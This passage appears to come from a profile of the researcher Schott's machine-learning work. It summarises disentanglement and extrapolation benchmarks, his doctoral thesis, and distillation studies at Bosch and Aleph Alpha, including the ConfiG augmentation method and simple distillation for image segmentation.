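They compared SlowVAE with two earlier methods that learn from image pairs, Ada-GVAE and permutation-contrastive learning (PCL). One measure was the average correlation, in percent, between each true factor and the coordinate that matches it best. On silhouettes of pedestrians from the street scenes, taken 0.15 seconds apart on average, SlowVAE scored 79.6, Ada-GVAE 67.6 and PCL 58.5. At 0.05 seconds, SlowVAE's lead over Ada-GVAE was smaller, at 66.1 to 62.6. On dSprites, a standard set of simple black-and-white shapes,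 SlowVAE scored 58.8 even when the team drew the changes uniformly, which violates SlowVAE's assumptions, while the other two scored below 47.

SlowVAE's advantage disappeared on Natural Sprites, a dataset of simple shapes that the team moved and resized according to the YouTube measurements. It scored 49.1, between Ada-GVAE's 48.4 and PCL's 51.7. The team attributes this partly to the scoring, which handles angles and categories badly. The best support for the theory is a control experiment in which the model did much worse with a Gaussian curve in place of the Laplace curve.

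All the real-world tests used object outlines that others had already extracted, so they did not test whether SlowVAE could find a pedestrian in a street scene. The theorem also does not cover factors that stay fixed throughout a video, such as the type of object, although Schott notes in the thesis that the model often separated shapes anyway.

### Values outside the training range

The theorem also requires the model to learn from the whole distribution of images, and this condition matters more for generalization. With many factors, no dataset contains every combination. During the internship at Amazon, Schott and colleagues tested what happens when some combinations are missing.

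They used four datasets in which every combination of factors exists: dSprites; Shapes3D, with rendered objects in a coloured room; MPI3D, with photographs of objects on a robotic finger; and CelebGlow, a new set of generated faces that vary in age, smile and hair colour. The task was to name the value of every factor in an image. The team divided each dataset in four ways:

- Random: any image can land in the training set.
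- Composition: every value occurs in training, but some combinations do not, such as small hearts and large squares without large hearts.
- Interpolation: values in the middle of a range are missing.
- Extrapolation: values at the upper end are missing.

In the extrapolation test on MPI3D, the training set covered five of six object colours, two of three camera heights, two of three background colours and 36 of 40 positions along each of two axes. Because these fractions multiply, holding out even these few values left only 30% of the images for training.

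Four of the 17 approaches were disentanglement methods, including SlowVAE. These learned a representation without labels, and a small network then learned to predict the factors from it. Ten others were networks trained directly on the labels, some with built-in assumptions about rotation or position. The remaining three were pretrained on ImageNet. In total, the team trained more than 2,000 models.

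The score was R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the factor), averaged over factors. A perfect model scores 100%. A model whose errors are as large as the factor's normal spread scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Schott and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on MPI3D, the most realistic set, where a selection of the scores looks like this:

| Approach | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
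|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 89 | −17 | −11 | −32 |
| PCL | 96 | 11 | 22 | −4 |
| Small convolutional network | 100 | 35 | 26 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 26 | 29 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet | 100 | 24 | 44 | 54 |
| DenseNet, first trained on ImageNet | 44 | 49 | 72 | 39 |

The DenseNet's low random score comes from unstable training, with a spread of 79 points between runs. Otherwise, networks that were almost perfect on familiar values fell to half their score or less on most of the other tests. Pretraining on ImageNet seems to help ResNet-50 extrapolate, but not on a computer-rendered version of the same scenes, where it scored 11 with pretraining and 15 without.

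Some tests were easy, such as composition on Shapes3D, where 16 of the 17 approaches scored above 93. The wall and floor always occupy the same part of the picture, so a network can read their colours from fixed pixels, whereas on MPI3D it first has to find the robotic finger. Extrapolation was hard even on Shapes3D, where the best score was 68.

The team then looked at images in which only one factor was outside the training range. The errors were mostly confined to that factor. For example, a network trained on small and medium hearts would misjudge the size of a large one but locate it about as well as usual, though with more variation between models. This goes against the common criticism that neural networks mix everything together.

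The networks tended to predict values within the range seen in training, closer to the training average than the true value was. If the average training position is 0.4 and the true position is 0.9, a typical network predicts something like 0.7. Networks with very different designs made similar errors. On three of the datasets, the correlation between any two models' predictions for the unfamiliar factor was at least 0.57, while their correlation with the true values was −0.48 or lower. Data augmentation did not improve the average extrapolation score, and a search over training settings for the small convolutional network found no better ones.

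These results weaken the case for disentanglement. The fairest comparison for SlowVAE is the small convolutional network, which has nearly the same architecture as SlowVAE's encoder, and on MPI3D that network did better on every test. Results on dSprites were more mixed. SlowVAE had the highest extrapolation score of all 17 approaches, 66.7, but several others were within a few points, and on composition it scored 21 while the best network scored 68.

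Schott and colleagues found that more disentangled representations went with better predictions, with a correlation of 0.63. However, they measured disentanglement partly on the test images, so the correlation may show little more than that a representation that holds up on unfamiliar images is useful there. In another experiment, the small readout network scored above 99 on every test when it received the true factors as input. A representation that stayed disentangled outside the training range would therefore solve the problem, but the encoders did not produce one, and the identifiability theorems do not guarantee one.

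Other groups had found related limits. In 2021, Montero and co-authors reported that disentanglement models also failed to generate unfamiliar combinations of factors in tests on dSprites and Shapes3D. Träuble and co-authors found that when two factors are correlated in the training data, the learned representation reproduces the correlation. Dittadi and co-authors also tested single factors outside the training range and found a similarly modest link between disentanglement and performance.

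One objection is that the task is impossible without further assumptions, because infinitely many functions fit the training images equally well but differ on other images. Schott accepts this in the thesis and concludes that a model needs the right inductive bias, an assumption that favours some of these functions over others. On this reading, the study shows that 17 popular sets of assumptions are wrong for the task. Schott also doubts that every factor should extrapolate. The argument that people can extrapolate rests on everyday examples, such as imagining a pink elephant, rather than on tests of people with these images.

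### The doctoral thesis and the neural coding paper

The thesis brings together the ABS paper and the three papers above. Schott defended it on 30 March 2022. His examiners were Bethge and Ullrich Köthe, a co-author of the Heidelberg segmentation paper. The thesis opens with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face. Schott argues that neural networks often learn similar shortcuts, such as recognizing a cow by the green pasture behind it, and that training data alone rarely rule them out. He proposes building in better inductive biases, with human vision as the standard for which kinds of generalization a model should achieve.

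The most useful new part is a cross-check of whether each method, which had worked on the problem it was designed for, also helped with the others. Schott drew on published results and some new experiments, and found that mostly they did not. Noise training gave only slight protection against adversarial examples. Another group had found ABS worse than an ordinary network on corrupted digits, while Schott, using a different network for comparison, found it about 10% better. Searching for the best hidden variables at test time, as ABS does, did not improve SlowVAE's disentanglement on unfamiliar combinations.

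Schott concludes that each method helps with one kind of distribution shift and makes little difference to the others. That is still better than adversarial training on MNIST, which improved L∞ robustness but reduced L0 robustness. He is more hopeful about combining methods. For example, combining the noise generator with repainted photographs worked better than using either alone. But several of these comparisons rest on preliminary or unpublished experiments, and a handful of tests is weak evidence of how a model will handle the many shifts it may encounter in use.

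In a 2023 paper, Bjerke, Schott, Klindt and colleagues built a model that explains the activity of many neurons through a few hidden variables and groups the neurons by which variables they follow. On recordings of grid cells, which help animals track their position, the model recovered separate groups and the doughnut-shaped space in which their activity moves.

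## Industry research at Bosch and Aleph Alpha, to 2026

At the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, Schott worked mostly on small image networks. Cars and other devices often cannot run the largest models, so much of this research is about how to give a small network the abilities of a large one without using as many labelled images.

### The two posts

Schott's papers give the Bosch address from early 2023, when the neural coding paper appeared, until 2025. The first version of *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Hein and colleagues, 2025) still lists Schott at Bosch. A revised version, which cites conferences from 2026, lists Schott at Aleph Alpha, with a note that the work was done at Bosch. The earliest dated paper with the Aleph Alpha address is *The Surprising Effectiveness of Canonical Knowledge Distillation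 for Semantic Segmentation* (Ali, Laube and colleagues, 2026), from April 2026. Schott therefore moved between 2025 and April 2026. Jan Hendrik Metzen, a Bosch co-author, had made the same move by December 2024, according to the affiliations in *Object-Focused Data Selection for Dense Prediction Tasks* (Popp, Metzen and colleagues, 2024).

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, develops small language models for companies and government agencies. Both papers that list Schott's affiliation as Aleph Alpha are about images and have Bosch co-authors, so they reveal little about Schott's work there.

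Aleph Alpha is becoming part of Cohere, a Toronto firm that also sells language models to businesses. The two signed a merger agreement on 16 September 2026, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. They plan to use the Cohere name and keep Heidelberg as a research centre. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls the deal an acquisition in substance, since Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and already backed Aleph Alpha, is leading Cohere's latest funding round, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026). The merger still needed regulators' approval in September, and it is unclear whether it has closed.

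Schott has no known public statements on AI safety, risk or policy.

### Shorter studies at Bosch

Schott was last author on four studies from 2023 and 2024. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, with Cathrin Elich as first author, is about networks that learn several tasks at once, such as labelling pixels and estimating depth. The gradients of different tasks can point in different directions, and researchers had often blamed poor results on these conflicts. Elich and co-authors found no evidence that such conflicts are peculiar to multi-task learning, and considered differences in gradient size more distinctive.

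*Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, led by Leonhard Hennicke, examines why classifiers trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion perform worse than those trained on photographs. The team trained some layers on real images and others on synthetic ones, and traced most of the performance gap to the final layers. Retraining only those layers on photographs gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the amount of real data needed.

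Labeling every pixel of a complex scene can take a person more than 90 minutes, so Popp and colleagues looked for a good way to choose which images to label. Their method uses large pretrained models to find individual objects, groups similar objects within each class, and picks one from each group, starting with the rarest class. It did better than the alternatives when some classes were rare, while methods that compare whole images did not reliably beat random selection.

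A-MoD, whose first author is Advait Gadhikar, reduces computation in transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. In a "mixture-of-depths" transformer, some layers process only the most relevant patches, usually selected by an extra trained component called a router. A-MoD selects them by reusing the previous layer's attention scores, so it adds no parameters. It improved ImageNet accuracy by up to two percentage points over standard routing.

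### ConfiG: images that expose a shortcut

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". For each image x, the student minimizes

−Σ_c t_c(x) · log f_c(x),

where t_c and f_c are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class c. The student thus learns how plausible the teacher finds every class, which is more than a label provides. But it learns this only for the training images, and Schott's study of 17 methods had shown how badly networks cope with values missing from training.

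Popp and colleagues address this problem with ConfiG, short for confidence-guided augmentation. Schott is the last of the paper's four authors and shares senior authorship. In their main example, the task is to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The training images show only young blond women without glasses and older, non-blond men with glasses. A student that relies only on hair colour classifies all of these images correctly, and copying the teacher's answers does not correct it, so it may later mistake a young blond man for a woman.

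The team compared a robust teacher with such a student and found 2,351 images on which they disagreed. Of these, 2,256 (96%) came from groups absent from training. But 14 of the 16 combinations of sex, age, hair colour and glasses were absent, so if all 16 were equally common, 87.5% of images would come from absent groups anyway. The better evidence is that teacher and student agreed much more often on groups seen in training than on the others.

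ConfiG uses these disagreements to create the missing training images. It first distils an auxiliary student from the real photographs, so that this student picks up their shortcuts. Stable Diffusion then reconstructs a photograph from a hidden code, with a text prompt naming a different class, which might turn a young blond woman into a young blond man. Finally, an optimizer adjusts the code to minimize

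f_y² + (1 − t_y)²,

where y is the new class. The first term is small when the student doubts that the image shows class y, and the second when the teacher is sure that it does.

Suppose that y is "male" and consider three possible images:

| Image | Teacher's confidence in "male" | Student's confidence in "male" | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older dark-haired man | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98² + 0.01² = 0.96 |
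| Young blond man | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.04 |
| Woman | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02² + 0.95² = 0.90 |

The image of the blond man has by far the lowest value. The student would learn nothing new from the image of the older man, and the image of the woman would have the wrong label. ActGen, the closest earlier method, also uses a student to guide the generator but has no teacher to check the class, so it can change a person's sex instead of their hair.

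The first version of the paper maximized t_y² + (1 − f_y)², which, like the revised objective, rewards disagreement. The squares were meant to speed up the search when the student starts out confident, but in this formula they slow it down. At a student confidence of 0.98, the magnitude of the slope with respect to that confidence is only 0.04, compared with 1.96 in the revised objective.

The paper also proves that suitable synthetic images narrow the gap between the student's error on the test data and its error on the training data. However, the proof holds the student fixed, so it does not show that training on these images improves the student. Suppose the student's average loss is 0.1 on the real training images, 1.5 on the synthetic ones and 1.0 on the test data. Mixing the two kinds of training image equally raises the training loss to 0.8, so the gap shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2 while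 the test loss stays at 1.0. The training data now include images the student handles poorly, but only experiments can show whether further training corrects this.

For those experiments, Popp and colleagues distilled CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, into a small vision transformer. They compared ConfiG with six other ways of generating images, including ActGen and Diff-Mix, which blends images from different classes. They gave each method about the same amount of computation for generation, enough for one ConfiG image or 28 Diff-Mix images per photograph.

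The table covers three datasets. CelebA-HQ is a higher-quality version of the celebrity photographs. SpuCo Birds shows waterbirds over water and landbirds over land in training, and adds the reverse combinations at test time. BAR shows people's actions in settings that differ between training and test. "Worst group" is the student's lowest accuracy on any combination of properties.

| Training images | CelebA-HQ, worst group | SpuCo Birds, worst group | BAR, all test images |
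|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 53.4% | 13.0% | 37.7% |
| Real and ActGen | 75.7% | 26.0% | 55.7% |
| Real and Diff-Mix | 70.6% | 32.1% | 59.3% |
| Real and ConfiG | 88.2% | 39.5% | 58.7% |
| Teacher, for comparison | 91.9% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

ConfiG nearly closes the gap to the teacher on faces, but not on birds or actions. On BAR, the difference between ConfiG and Diff-Mix is well within the variation between training runs. On 100 ImageNet classes, the small transformer reached 80.0% with ConfiG, 78.4% with ActGen and 71.5% with real images alone.

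On faces, changing the class in the prompt brought worst-group accuracy to 87.0% without optimizing for disagreement between teacher and student, so much of the success there does not depend on that disagreement. The optimization matters more on the other datasets, where it added about 6 points for birds and 15 for actions. On the action dataset, BAR, AutoAugment, a standard set of automatic image manipulations, reached 61.7% without synthetic images, more than ConfiG with simple cropping. Combining AutoAugment and ConfiG gave 69.8%.

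ConfiG's largest assumption is that the teacher is robust. Users do not have to list the student's shortcuts, but they do have to make sure that the teacher does not share them. In the bird experiment, CLIP did poorly at choosing between "waterbird" and "landbird" because the names mention the background. In the revised paper, the team asked CLIP about finer bird categories and grouped the answers, a remedy that depends on knowing about the problem. With a weaker teacher on CelebA-HQ, the students did worse, though ConfiG still beat Diff-Mix, by 90.2% to 86.6% on average across groups.

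ConfiG uses its generator only during training, so the trained student avoids the slow search of ABS. The method so far covers only whole-image classification. Popp and colleagues leave object detection to future work because it would require control over which part of an image changes.

### Simple distillation for image segmentation

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a single street photograph can require more than half a million predictions. Many researchers have designed distillation methods specifically for this task, some of which treat object boundaries separately. Muhammad Ali of the University of Freiburg and colleagues tested whether such methods are worth their extra computation. Ali is the first of the paper's six authors, and Schott is the fourth.

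They compared the special methods with two older ones. Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities at each pixel. Feature distillation also compares the networks' internal representations, and minimizes the average of

‖r(F_student) − F_teacher‖²,

where F is the list of internal values at one position in the image and r is a learned linear map that gives the student's list the same length as the teacher's.

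The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels correctly assigned to that class by the number assigned to it in the prediction, the true labels or both, and averages the results over classes. If 100 pixels show a car and the network marks 90 as car, 80 of them correctly, the score for cars is 80/110, or 73%.

Studies usually give every method the same number of training steps, but a step can take three times as long in one method as in another. The team mainly compared feature and logit distillation with CIRKD, which also matches relations between pixels in different images and keeps a memory of earlier ones. After 40,000 steps on Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, feature distillation scored 73.7 and CIRKD 73.5, but feature distillation took 9.2 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and CIRKD took 30.2. With equal computing time,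 feature distillation beat CIRKD by 1.9 points and logit distillation beat it by 2.9.

Ali and colleagues then trained for much longer, with stronger image augmentation and settings tuned for each budget. The table gives the best score and the GPU hours needed to reach it. ADE20K is a more varied set of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes.

| Training | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 76.3 (67 hours) | 37.7 (250 hours) |
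| CIRKD | 77.0 (44 hours) | 40.7 (260 hours) |
| Logit distillation | 77.7 (89 hours) | 39.4 (240 hours) |
| Feature distillation | 79.0 (55 hours) | 41.1 (157 hours) |
| Teacher, for comparison | 79.8 | 44.4 |

On Cityscapes, the best student nearly matched a teacher with about four times as many parameters. Feature distillation also performed best on ADE20K, but CIRKD beat logit distillation there, so simple methods do not always outperform specialized ones. Ali and colleagues suggest that dense predictions already contain much of the structure that the specialized methods are designed to add, and argue that researchers should prefer methods that keep improving with more computation.

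Feature distillation did not improve when the team added 20,000 unlabeled street images, while a student trained only on the teacher's class probabilities rose to 79.0 after 320 GPU hours. The team thinks matching internal features is more sensitive to distribution shift. A stronger teacher with a different architecture, which scored 83.7 on Cityscapes, improved its student by only 0.1 points and required more than three times the compute.

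The evidence against special methods is narrower than the paper's general conclusion. CIRKD was the only special method in the comparisons of computing time, partly because code for several recent methods was unavailable. For the others, the team compared published improvements over differing baselines, where feature distillation led by just 0.2 points on each dataset. The long-run scores are the best validation results among many settings, which probably inflates them somewhat for all the methods. All the students were convolutional networks of one family, so the ranking may differ for transformers or much smaller students. The computing times also exclude training the teacher.
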